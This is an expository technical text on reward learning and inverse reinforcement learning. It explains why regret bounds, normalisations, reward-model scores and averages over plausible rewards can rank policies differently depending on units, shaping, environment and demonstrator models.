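A regret bound of 0.85 doesn't show that the policy is safe. A regret of 0.85 is equivalent to 1.7 immediate collisions if the weight on a collision is −0.5, and to 8.5 if the weight is −0.1. The normalisation allows both weights, and the bound alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Nobody can choose a sensible limit for the bound without knowing what a unit of regret amounts to. A limit of 2, for example, would have accepted the policy that ignored other cars, even though it might look strict next to a maximum of 10. That policy averaged 13.65 collisions, while the policy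 with a bound of 0.85 averaged none.

The number also depends on details unrelated to the driver or the owner. Suppose the robot's owner values a delivery exactly as much as avoiding a collision. The table shows policy A's regret relative to B under four conventions.

| Convention | Weight of a delivery | Penalty for a collision | A's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery is worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
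| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1, deliveries counted in tens | 0.91 (per ten) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The owner's preferences and the robot's behaviour are the same in every row. Trinh and colleagues use the convention in the third row, so readers can't directly compare raw regrets even between two papers that share some authors. In the last row, only the unit used to record the deliveries has changed.

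Potential shaping has a similar effect. Adding the loading-bay terms from the earlier example, 5 for entering and −5 for leaving or finishing there, changes no policy's value for a robot that starts outside the bay. But the absolute weights now sum to 12 instead of 2, so A's normalised regret is 0.08 instead of 0.5. Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that a reward function can have a very large norm even though the best and worst policies have almost the same value. A regret that is tiny relative to that norm may therefore be nearly the whole difference in value between the best and worst policies.

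### Normalised regret

One reply is to measure regret against the values of policies instead of the size of the weights. Trinh and colleagues take this route. They argue that thresholds in raw reward units are "uninterpretable", because scaling and shifting give equivalent rewards, and they propose dividing the regret by the gap between the best policy and one that chooses its actions uniformly at random. Skalse and colleagues instead divide by the gap between the best and the worst policy. Either way, the formula is

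normalised regret = (V_best − V) / (V_best − V_low)

where V_low is the value of the random policy or the worst one. If we replace every V with kV + d, the two copies of d cancel in the numerator and again in the denominator, and k then cancels between them. Potential shaping and the units of the features no longer matter either. If the worst policy is the lower endpoint, the result always lies between 0 and 1. With the random policy it can exceed 1, since a policy can be worse than random. The fraction is undefined if the two endpoints have the same value.

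A threshold on normalised regret is meaningful. In a study with eleven participants, Trinh and colleagues had a robot stop asking for demonstrations when a cautious bound on its normalised regret fell to 0.3. At that point, given the demonstrations, the robot had probably lost at most 30 per cent of the gap in performance between the best policy and random behaviour.

How bad a 30 per cent loss is depends on the endpoints used to normalise it. Suppose the delivery robot's best possible policy is B, worth 7. A robot that moves at random makes one delivery and has five collisions, so it is worth −4. The worst possible policy makes no deliveries and has 33 collisions, so it is worth −33. With the random policy as the lower endpoint, C's normalised regret is 4/11, or 36 per cent, so C fails a 30 per cent threshold. With the worst policy as the lower endpoint, C's regret is 4/40, or 10 per cent,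 so it passes easily despite making only three deliveries. A's regret falls from 9 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Normalising against a terrible policy that nobody would ever use makes other suboptimal policies look closer to perfect.

The choice of endpoints doesn't affect comparisons under a single reward function. C's regret is four times A's with either denominator. When several reward functions are still plausible, each has its own denominator, so the choice of endpoints affects how much weight each one gets in the comparison.

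The upper endpoint causes a different problem, because regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available, which may not be good enough. B has a normalised regret of zero whichever lower endpoint we choose, yet it still hits something once per episode. An owner who can't accept that couldn't rule out B with any threshold on normalised regret, but could with a limit on the average number of collisions.

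## Checking whether the data determine a ranking of the policies

The ranking of the policies can be unknown even if it doesn't depend on the unit of reward. The delivery robot's policies rank B, A, C if a collision is as bad as a delivery is good, but B, C, A if it is twice as bad. Choosing between these orders requires evidence about how the owner weighs collisions against deliveries. Whether the owner's behaviour is enough evidence depends on what the data leave undetermined besides the scale.

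### When two rewards rank every policy alike

The check relies on the theorem we used earlier, that in a fixed environment scaling, shaping and redistribution are the only changes of reward that preserve the complete ranking of the policies. Skalse and Abate (2022) first proved it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. We have already seen that these changes preserve the ranking, but it is harder to prove that no other change does.

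We can see why by considering mixtures of policies. If the robot's policies A, B and C are worth 6, 7 and 3, A ties with a mixture that uses B in 75 per cent of episodes and C in the rest, because 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6. A complete ranking includes such mixtures, so any other reward with the same complete ranking must produce the same tie, which again puts A's value three-quarters of the way from C's to B's. Every other policy likewise keeps its relative position between the best and the worst. Each policy's new value is therefore kV + d, where V is its original value and k and d are the same for every policy. Once we rescale to remove k, the two rewards differ only by a change that adds the same constant to every policy's value, and only shaping and redistribution can do that.

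This gives a test for any kind of data, based on how the rewards that would fit unlimited data differ from one another. If they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution, the data determine the complete ranking of the policies, and with it every ratio of value differences. If they differ in any other way, some pair of policies is ordered differently under different fitting rewards. The data may still determine which of the two policies we care about is better, since that only requires the same policy to have the higher value under every fitting reward.

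Data from a softmax demonstrator determine the ranking of the policies. If β is known, the choices determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. If β is unknown, the reward's scale is also undetermined. These are exactly the changes to the reward that do not alter the ranking. Skalse and Abate conclude that an IRL algorithm with the right softmax model will converge on a reward with the true policy ordering, and that the same holds for maximum causal entropy demonstrators.

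### Using the log of the behaviour as a reward

For maximum causal entropy demonstrators, van der Laan and colleagues show how to rank the policies without choosing among the rewards that fit the data. Their method treats the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities as if it were the reward.

To see why this works, write π₀ for the demonstrator's policy and rearrange the formula from Cao and colleagues that we met earlier:

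τ log π₀(x | s) = R(s, x) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)

If R is the true reward, v(s) is the demonstrator's value of being in state s, including the bonus for unpredictability. The last two terms are a shaping term with v as the potential. Now let any policy π run in the same environment, and add up both sides with discounting. The v of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state's term is left:

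τ V_log(π) = V_R(π) − E[v(s₀)]

V_log(π) is the value of π when the reward is log π₀. The term E[v(s₀)] is unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy from another:

V_R(π₁) − V_R(π₂) = τ [V_log(π₁) − V_log(π₂)]

The terms in the square brackets depend only on the demonstrator's choice probabilities and the transition law. The temperature τ multiplies all the differences, so it affects their size but never their sign.

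Suppose a task has one step and three actions, which the demonstrator picks 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The logarithms of these frequencies are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. We can use them to rank any policies we like:

| Policy | Value with log π₀ as the reward |
|---|---|
| Always action 1 | −0.36 |
| The demonstrator's own mixture | −0.80 |
| Actions 1 and 3, half the time each | −1.33 |
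| Always action 2 | −1.61 |
| Always action 3 | −2.30 |

Mixing the best and the worst action beats always taking the middle one by 0.28τ. The order of the frequencies isn't enough to establish this, because it depends on the reward gap between actions 1 and 2 being larger than the gap between actions 2 and 3. The lead is 0.28 if τ is 1 and 28 if τ is 100, but the mixture is ahead either way. The table also shows that "always action 1" improves on the demonstrator, so the method doesn't simply favor policies that imitate the demonstrator.

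When a task has several steps, the action that the demonstrator takes more often can be the worse one. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where the left branch leads to a junction with two equally good exits and the right branch leads to a single corridor. There is no discounting, τ is 1, and the only reward is 0.3 for taking the right branch. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator values the entropy of its choices as well as reward, and the choice at the junction adds log 2, or about 0.69, of entropy. It therefore goes left 60 per cent of the time, although going right earns more reward.

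The log policy corrects for this. The left route includes two choices, with probabilities 0.597 and 0.5, so its value is log 0.597 + log 0.5 = −1.21. The right route includes only one, and its value is log 0.403 = −0.91. The right route's value is higher by 0.30, which is the true difference in reward.

Van der Laan and colleagues also apply the theorem to changes in the available options. For example, a hospital might want to know how much worse off its physicians would be, by their own standards, if it removed one treatment and they chose again from the rest. Shaping does not affect how the physicians would choose, so the log policy is enough to calculate both their new behaviour and the resulting change in value.

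The method assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy that relies on an action the demonstrator never takes can't get a finite value. Rare actions cause a milder version of this problem because very small probabilities are hard to measure.

### Data that leave the order open

Now suppose the demonstrator in the three-action task always picks action 1. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 would explain this, and so would rewards of 10, 0 and 5. Action 2 is better than action 3 under the first set and worse under the second. More recordings would not help, because a demonstrator who always picks the best action gives no evidence about how the other actions rank.

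Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. Still, some demonstrations of optimal behaviour determine the ranking. If the demonstrator in the three-action task treats actions 1 and 2 as equally good and avoids action 3, a policy ranks higher the less often it takes action 3. But Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal. They also prove that if the demonstrator breaks ties, showing only some of the best actions, the data may not even determine which policies are optimal.

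Knowing the features of the reward helps, but it isn't always enough to rank every policy. When the robot's owner always took policy B, we could infer that a collision was between two-thirds and five times as bad as a delivery was good. Policy A beats C if 10a − 4c is more than 3a, which means c is less than 1.75a. That threshold is inside the range, so the data rank B first but don't determine whether A or C is second. This is enough for an owner who only wants to pick the best policy, but not for one whose building can't accommodate B and who has to choose between A and C.

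Rankings of recordings can also fail to determine a ranking of the policies if the person who ranks the recordings never errs. Suppose someone ranks recording X above Y and Y above Z. Returns of 10, 6 and 0 for X, Y and Z fit this ranking, and so do returns of 10, 4 and 0. A policy that produces X or Z with equal probability has an expected return of 5 in both cases. It is therefore worse than a policy that always produces Y if Y's return is 6, but better if Y's return is 4.

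In an environment with any randomness, almost every policy can produce different recordings, each with some probability. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons of recordings are therefore insufficient in stochastic environments, even for finding the best policy. If the environment and the policies are deterministic and every run starts in the same state, each policy produces a single recording, so ranking the recordings also ranks the policies.

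An evaluator can get the missing information by asking whether someone would rather have Y for certain or an even chance of X or Z. Enough answers determine everything about the returns except their unit and zero, which aren't needed for a ranking. Noisy comparisons of complete runs also provide this information if the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Keeping the environment the same

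Potential shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of the policies only because they shift every policy's value by the same amount, and whether they do so depends on the environment. If the policies run under different conditions from the demonstrations, or from one another, the ranking may depend on a part of the reward that the data don't determine.

The transition law has to be the same as in the demonstrations. In the earlier example, turning left took the robot into an empty or a crowded corridor with equal probability, and nobody could tell from its choices whether the rewards were 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. Suppose the building gets busier and the left turn now leads to the crowded corridor nine times out of ten. The turn is then worth 0.4 under the first pair of rewards and still worth 2 under the second. If turning right is worth 1, it is better than turning left under the first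 pair but worse under the second.

Even a tiny change in the probability of an empty corridor can matter. Rewards of 1,002 and −998 also average 2, so they fit the original choices too, but if that probability falls from 50 to 49.9 per cent, the left turn is worth 0 under those rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition law, however small, some rewards that fit the old behaviour rank policies in nearly opposite orders to each other in the new environment.

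The problem remains even if rewards can't depend on the next state, because the shaping term in the log policy contains an average of v over next states, calculated with the old transition law. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that identifying value differences under another transition law generally requires further assumptions. Tran and colleagues point out the same limitation in transport planning, where a reward that reproduces how people travel today may not give credible predictions about a new toll or a road closure.

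In these results, the reward can be any function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if we know that the reward belongs to a smaller set. If the robot's owner cares only about deliveries and collisions, a finding that c = 2a also applies in another building. Carrying a ranking over to a new environment therefore relies on the features being right, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

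The evaluator must also use the same discount factor as the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at γ = 0.9 and the potential is 100 for the loading bay and zero elsewhere. This potential adds 90 to the reward for entering the bay and subtracts 100 on leaving. For a robot that leaves after one step, the discounted total is 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the potential has no effect on behaviour and the data can't rule it out. An evaluator who used γ = 0.95 would get 90 − 95 = −5 for every such visit. With a potential of 10,000 the penalty would be 500, enough to rank any policy that uses the bay below every policy that avoids it.

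Van der Laan and colleagues assume the demonstrator's discount factor is known, because estimating it from choices requires extra assumptions or other information.

All the policies also need the same starting states, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the value of a run. If policy A starts its test runs in the loading bay and B starts at the charging point, an arbitrary potential for the bay changes A's value but not B's. Moving all the policies together to a new set of starting states is safe, provided the demonstrations covered those states. Skalse and Abate note that if two rewards order policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every other distribution.

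Episode length matters when the data come from preferences. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is potential shaping and raises every policy's value by c/(1 − γ). In a task that ends, adding the constant is no longer potential shaping, because Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states. It then raises the value of longer episodes by more, as we saw earlier.

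Suppose people have compared only clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so the comparisons contain no information about the constant. But if one policy finishes in 50 steps with a total reward of 10 and another takes 80 steps and earns 8, adding 0.1 per step gives totals of 15 and 16 and reverses their order. If the policies being evaluated differ in episode length, the evaluator should also include pairs of clips that differ in length.

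### Scores for answers to different prompts

For a language model trained on human preferences, the prompt is the starting state and the answer is the action. Developers train a separate *reward model* to score each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

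*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts, because only differences in score matter. The preference data therefore don't constrain these constants. A trained reward model still assigns some level to each prompt's scores, but that level comes from the network and how it was trained, not from people's preferences.

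Suppose model A scores 8 on a translation prompt and 2 on a mathematics prompt, while model B scores 9 and 3. B is better on both, but if A is tested only on translation and B only on mathematics, A appears to win by 8 to 3. Subtracting 10 from every translation score would fit the preference data just as well, and A would then lose by −2 to 3. A milder version of this error occurs when both models answer both kinds of prompt but in different proportions. If they answer the same prompts equally often, any constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels, and B leads by 1.

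Comparing policies on the same prompts deals with the level of the scores, but their scale can still differ between prompts. The usual method assumes the same β for every prompt. Suppose policy A leads by 1 on one prompt and policy B leads by 2 on another, so that B wins on average. If the raters were four times as careful on the second prompt, their care inflated B's lead, which is only 0.5 on the first prompt's scale, and A wins on average. An error in β can't change which policy wins if the error is the same for all prompts or if one policy leads on every prompt.

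### What a slightly wrong reward can cost

With limited data, the learned reward is unlikely to match the true one exactly, even after scaling and shaping. The policy-ordering theorem covers only whether two rewards order policies the same way, so it can't distinguish a small mismatch from a large one. In *STARC* ("standardised reward comparison"), Skalse and colleagues introduce a family of distances that measure the size of the mismatch.

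To calculate a STARC distance, we replace each reward by a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution. We then divide it by its size, which removes the scale, and measure how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step is to pick any reference policy, calculate its value V in each state, and use

E[ R(s, x, s′) − V(s) + γ V(s′) ]

In a one-step task with a uniformly random reference policy, this means subtracting the average reward. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 become 5, 0 and −5, and the rewards 10, 0 and 5 become 5, −5 and 0. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length and taking half the distance between the results gives 0.5. This version of the scale runs from 0 for identical policy orderings to 1 for opposite ones. The distance between the rewards 10, 5, 0 and 10, 6, 0 is about 0.06.

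Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the cost of ranking with the wrong reward. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the one we use. If R₂ puts policy π₂ level with or ahead of π₁, then

V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max V₁ − min V₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left-hand side is the loss, measured by the true reward, from choosing π₂ over π₁. The bracketed term is the gap between the best and the worst policy. The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. Dividing by the gap gives a bound on the normalised loss, which holds in any unit of reward.

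In the three-action task, where the true rewards are 10, 5 and 0, a wrong reward at a larger distance from the true one permits a much larger loss. If we rank with 10, 6 and 0, our worst mistake is to choose action 2 over a policy that takes action 1 in 60 per cent of cases and action 3 in the rest. Both score 6 under the wrong reward, but their true values are 5 and 6, so we lose 10 per cent of the range. If we rank with 10, 0 and 5, we might choose action 3 over an even mixture of actions 1 and 2. Both score 5 under the wrong reward, but their true values are 0 and 7.5, so we lose 75 per cent of the range.

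The bound limits the loss in value from a ranking mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct. At any distance above zero, two policies with nearly equal values can change places.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. For any two rewards, there is a pair of policies for which the loss is at least some fixed multiple of the distance, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Any other measure with both the upper and lower bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

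Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how well each measure correlated with regret, counting only the loss from optimising the wrong reward. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures that do not remove redistribution over next states.

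Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot arm, one of the rewards was the true reward plus random shaping, so its distance from the true reward should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too high because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. The four estimates were in the expected order, so they were useful for ranking the rewards but not as distances.

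An evaluator who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate its distance from the learned one. The measure is still useful in simulations, where the experimenter sets the true reward, and for checking how far apart the rewards that fit the data are.

### When the demonstrator doesn't follow the model

All the positive results so far assume that the demonstrator chooses as the model predicts. A wrong β does not change the ranking, but Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only departure from the softmax model under which the complete ranking is guaranteed to be correct. For the maximum causal entropy model, the only such departure is a wrong weight on unpredictability, which is the same kind of error. If the model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, any departure from that assumption can make the ranking wrong.

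In the three-action task, the frequencies of 70, 20 and 10 per cent put an even mixture of actions 1 and 3 ahead of action 2. If a quarter of the choices were slips, in which the demonstrator picked an action at random, the frequencies without them would have been about 82, 16 and 2 per cent, and action 2 would lead by 0.14τ. The order reverses once slips make up more than 22.5 per cent of the choices, and the recordings don't show how many slips there were.

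Finding the best policy requires weaker assumptions than ranking all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that inference with the softmax model identifies the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. The random slips don't affect this result, since action 1 is still the most frequent. An evaluator who distrusts the noise model can therefore be more confident about which policy is best than about the order of the others.

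Even that weaker condition fails at the fork. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator went left 60 per cent of the time, although right was better by 0.30. An analyst who assumed the ordinary softmax rule, which gives the demonstrator no bonus for unpredictability, would conclude from the same recordings that left was better by log(0.597/0.403), or 0.39. Both models fit the recordings perfectly but imply opposite preferences between the two routes.

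The ranking also depends on the assumption that β is positive. Someone who follows the softmax rule with a reward of −R and a β of −1 behaves exactly like someone with a reward of R and a β of 1, but ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order. We can reasonably assume that a skilled driver does better than chance, but we base this on what we know about drivers, because no record of the driver's choices could establish it.

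A nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, even if its only error is a small one in the discount factor or the transition law. Skalse and Abate, who had presumed otherwise in 2022, proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). However small the error in either, the learned reward can be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which is about the distance between the rewards 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5. The discount factor is a particular worry, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

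They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Any reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders. Dividing both by a million without changing β makes a softmax demonstrator choose almost at random under either one, so its behaviour is nearly identical under both. A slight error in the recorded frequencies is enough to reverse the ranking. Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't prevent this, because a large shaping term can supply the required size while the differences between policies stay tiny. The danger is greatest when the demonstrator is close to indifferent, so an observed split of 51 to 49 is much weaker evidence of an order than a split of 90 to 10.

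These theorems describe the worst case over a very broad set of rewards, including many that nobody would seriously propose. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set might avoid some of the bad cases, but warn that this isn't straightforward, because the restricted set must still contain the true reward. The theorems don't establish how often a typical error in the model changes a typical ranking.

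Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people instead discount hyperbolically, so that their preferences between two later rewards can change as the earlier one approaches, and that they are often sensitive to risk. In a 2021 empirical study using many models of human behaviour from psychology, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model gets closer to the truth.

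## Ranking policies when several reward functions remain plausible

Limited data often leave several reward functions plausible, and these can differ in more than scale. Suppose two remain plausible for the delivery robot, each with probability one half. Under the *low-penalty* reward, a collision cancels a fifth of a delivery (a = 1, c = 0.2), and under the *high-penalty* reward, it cancels 1.6 deliveries (a = 1, c = 1.6).

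| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Value, low penalty | Value, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Policy A leads policy B by 1.4 under the low-penalty reward and trails it by 2.8 under the high-penalty one. Averaging the two differences puts B ahead by 0.7.

That average assumes that a delivery is worth the same under both rewards. We can't infer this from the owner's choices, because they leave the scale of each reward undetermined. When we tested claims about a single reward function, we replaced every value V with kV + d. Now each reward function has its own k and d, and a ranking is independent of convention only if it stays the same for every combination of them.

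### Averages depend on the unit

The table averages A's lead over B under four conventions.

| Convention | A − B, low penalty | A − B, high penalty | Average | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery is worth 1 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −0.7 | B |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 1.167 | −1.077 | 0.045 | A |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 1.373 | −1.484 | −0.056 | B |
| A collision costs 1 | 7 | −1.75 | 2.625 | A |

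If k₁ multiplies the low-penalty reward and k₂ the high-penalty one, A's average lead is ½(1.4k₁ − 2.8k₂), so A is ahead whenever k₁ is more than twice k₂. Scaling each reward so that its absolute weights sum to 1 gives k₁/k₂ = 2.17, while making the squared weights sum to 1 gives 1.85, so A is ahead under the first convention and behind under the second.

Whenever two plausible rewards disagree about which of two policies is better, we can make either policy have the higher average value by choosing a large enough unit for the reward that favours it. The levels don't matter, because each d cancels when we subtract one policy's value from the other's.

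Many researchers deal with this by fixing a norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Brown and Niekum hold the sum of the absolute weights at 1. Brown and colleagues hold the Euclidean length at 1, and reason that a fixed scale lets them compare the relative performance of policies over the posterior. Both conventions are easy to apply, and neither depends on which policies are being compared, so adding a policy can't change the order of the others. But the two conventions give different rankings of A and B, and the owner's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either convention.

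A norm also depends on features that don't affect the comparison. Suppose the low-penalty reward includes a weight of −2 on noise, and A and B are equally noisy. Noise doesn't affect which of them is better, but its weight raises the sum of the absolute weights from 1.2 to 3.2. A's lead under that reward shrinks from 1.17 to 0.44, and B has the higher average by 0.32.

Economists have long faced this problem when adding up different people's utilities. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) precisely define a common unit using a change to the outcome that raises everyone's utility by the same amount and can be described without reference to anyone's preferences. In their simplest example, each person's utility rises by t when they receive t more units of some good, so a utility difference of t means the same thing for everyone.

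This account gives at least two possible units for the robot. If one more delivery adds 1 to the value under both rewards, the first row of the table applies and B is ahead. If one fewer collision adds 1 under both, the last row applies and A is ahead. Caradonna and Raines likewise note that, for people, several units may qualify, each generally leads to a different social ranking, and choosing between them takes further economic or normative considerations. An evaluator who averages with a = 1 assumes that how much a delivery matters is unrelated to the owner's uncertain attitude to collisions. That may well be reasonable for a courier firm that earns a fixed fee per parcel, but the evidence for it would come from the firm's accounts, not the demonstrations.

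If we know β, the demonstrator's noise level can serve as the common unit. If we fix both β and a norm, we are not only choosing a unit but also predicting how often the owner will make a given mistake, and that prediction can be wrong.

### Worst cases depend on the level too

A cautious evaluator might compare the policies by their worst values instead. A's worst value is 3.6 and B's is 6.4, so B looks safer. Subtracting 10 from every value under the low-penalty reward doesn't change how the policies compare under that reward, but A's values become −0.8 and 3.6, and B's become −2.2 and 6.4. The worst values are now −0.8 for A and −2.2 for B, so A looks safer.

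A shift like this can easily happen by accident, because a learned reward may contain an arbitrary constant. The 5th percentile of a policy's value has the same weakness as the minimum, because both sort values from different reward functions into a single list.

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change regret as it does value, but regret still depends on the reward's scale. A's worst regret is 2.8, under the high-penalty reward, and B's is 1.4, under the low-penalty one, so B is the cautious choice. If each reward function is rescaled so that its absolute weights sum to 1, the worst regrets become 1.08 for A and 1.17 for B, which makes A the cautious choice. If the weights are instead rescaled to a Euclidean length of 1, the worst regrets are 1.48 and 1.37, and the cautious choice is B again.

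Worst-case regret is useless without some limit on the size of the rewards, because any policy that is suboptimal under some plausible reward has unlimited regret. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that worst-case methods therefore restrict the rewards to a bounded set, usually a box in which every reward lies between −1 and 1, but object that nobody knows what bias the box introduces compared with another bounded set.

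### Where every plausible reward agrees

A and B both beat C under both rewards, and no choice of units or levels can change that. This suggests ranking policies by unanimity, where one policy ranks above another if its value is at least as high under every plausible reward and strictly higher under at least one. The resulting ranking is partial because it places A and B above C but doesn't order A and B.

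Values are linear in the weights, so a policy that wins at both c = 0.2 and c = 1.6 also wins at every penalty in between. We therefore don't need to decide how many intermediate hypotheses to include or how probable each one is.

The test extends to richer sets of rewards. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) calculate the smallest and largest difference in value between two policies over all the rewards that fit the data. If both numbers have the same sign, the order is settled. In their example, a three-lane road has balls, squares and triangles on it, and an imaginary person, Alice, has true rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for them. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left, and under her rewards the first is better by 0.39.

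The algorithm didn't have access to Alice's rewards. It received one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between recordings, all consistent with her preferences. The difference in value could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so these six pieces of feedback did not determine which policy Alice would prefer.

The two endpoints depend on Lazzati and Metelli's requirement that every reward be between 0 and 1, but they have opposite signs whatever the unit. Their best single estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. The positive midpoint doesn't show that steering right is better. For the robot, the midpoint of the two differences is ½(1.4k₁ − 2.8k₂), the same as the average, so its sign also changes with the units. Alice's rewards are also assumed to be non-negative, with zero for an empty stretch of road. If she disliked triangles, the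 true reward would be outside the set whatever the unit.

The main weakness of unanimity is that it may leave most pairs of policies unranked. Adding a plausible reward that disagrees can only make the ranking less complete. If just one of 10,000 rewards sampled from a posterior has c = 6a, B cannot rank above C. Under a softmax model, no choice rules out a reward entirely, because any choice could have been a mistake, so somebody has to decide which rewards are too improbable to count.

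### The probability that one policy is better

A less strict approach is to add up the probability of the rewards under which one policy beats another. This is the *probability of superiority*:

P(A beats B) = probability of all rewards R with V_R(A) > V_R(B)

For the robot, A beats B with probability 0.5, and A and B each beat C with probability 1. Each comparison uses a single reward function, so the units and levels don't affect the result. A stray sample with c = 6a now lowers the probability by one part in 10,000 instead of blocking the result.

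Ranking policies by which is probably better also leaves out the size of a loss. Suppose a reckless policy D makes 10 deliveries but has 12 collisions. D is worth 7.6 under the low-penalty reward and −9.2 under the high-penalty one, while C is worth 3 under both. If the low-penalty reward had a probability of 60 per cent, D would probably be better than C. But under the high-penalty reward, D falls short of C by 12.2, more than three times B's lead over C. Many owners would want to take that into account, but weighing a loss under one reward against a gain under the other again requires a common unit.

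The probabilities also depend on the prior, so a normalisation used to define the prior can affect them. Suppose we have no data and know only that a and c are positive, and that A beats B when c is less than two-thirds of a. Three priors that all look neutral give different probabilities that A beats B. The probability is 0.40 if we spread probability evenly over weights that sum to 1, 0.37 if we spread it evenly over weights of Euclidean length 1, and 0.33 if a and c are each uniform between 0 and 1. These differences usually shrink with plenty of data, but the prior may still have a lot of influence when the data don't settle which policy is better.

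Pairwise probabilities don't always produce a ranking. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical article on combining the verdicts of different people or moral theories, contains an example that carries over directly. Suppose three actions have these values under three possible rewards:

| | Reward R (40%) | Reward S (30%) | Reward T (30%) |
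|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Action 2 is better than action 1 with probability 0.7, action 3 is better than action 2 with probability 0.7, and action 1 is better than action 3 with probability 0.6, so whichever action we choose, another one is probably better.

A high threshold makes cycles less likely. Any one reward function is consistent with at most n − 1 of the n comparisons in a cycle of n policies, so the comparisons can't all have a probability above (n − 1)/n. If we report an order only when its probability is above 95 per cent, a cycle must contain more than 20 policies. If we report an order only when it holds under every plausible reward function, cycles can't occur.

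### Scaling by the values of the candidates

Normalised regret seems a promising way to put several rewards on a common scale. Under each reward, we can score every policy by its regret, scaled so that the best candidate gets 0 and the worst gets 1. We then average each policy's scores across the rewards, and a lower average is better.

| Candidates | Mean normalised regret of A | Mean normalised regret of B | Ahead |
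|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.500 | 0.500 | Neither |
| A, B, C | 0.412 | 0.113 | B |
| A, B, C, D | 0.090 | 0.113 | A |

With only policies A and B, the worse one under each reward has a normalised regret of 1, so the method only adds up probabilities. Adding C puts B well ahead, and adding D puts A ahead.

Nobody would choose D, since A makes as many deliveries with a third of the collisions. But including D changes the denominator, which is the gap between the best and worst candidates. Under the high-penalty reward, that gap grows from 3.4 to 15.6, so A's regret of 2.8 falls from 82 per cent of the gap to 18 per cent. Under the low-penalty reward, C is still the worst candidate, so the gap stays the same. An engineer who wanted A to win could therefore add a bad enough policy to the comparison.

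Dividing by the standard deviation of the candidates' values doesn't solve the problem. With A, B and C on the list, B leads by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. With D added, A leads by 0.07. Duplicates also change the standard deviation, although they don't change the range. If we now list C three times instead of once, B leads again, by 0.02. A developer who submits several nearly identical versions of one policy could unintentionally change the order of two others. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* applies several normalisation methods to utility functions and checks for properties including "cloning indifference" and two conditions on irrelevant options.

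We can prevent these reversals by fixing a reference set of policies before the comparison starts and using it for every list of candidates. This replaces what *Statistical normalization methods* calls a "narrow" method, which normalises afresh in each decision, with a "broad" one, which uses the same scale for all decisions. The article proves that every narrow method can lead to cycles like the one above. It also argues that only a broad method allows a decision to matter more under one theory than under another, as it should when, say, a lie is trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian. But a broad method is much harder to use, because it requires some idea of how all the options that might ever come up are distributed.

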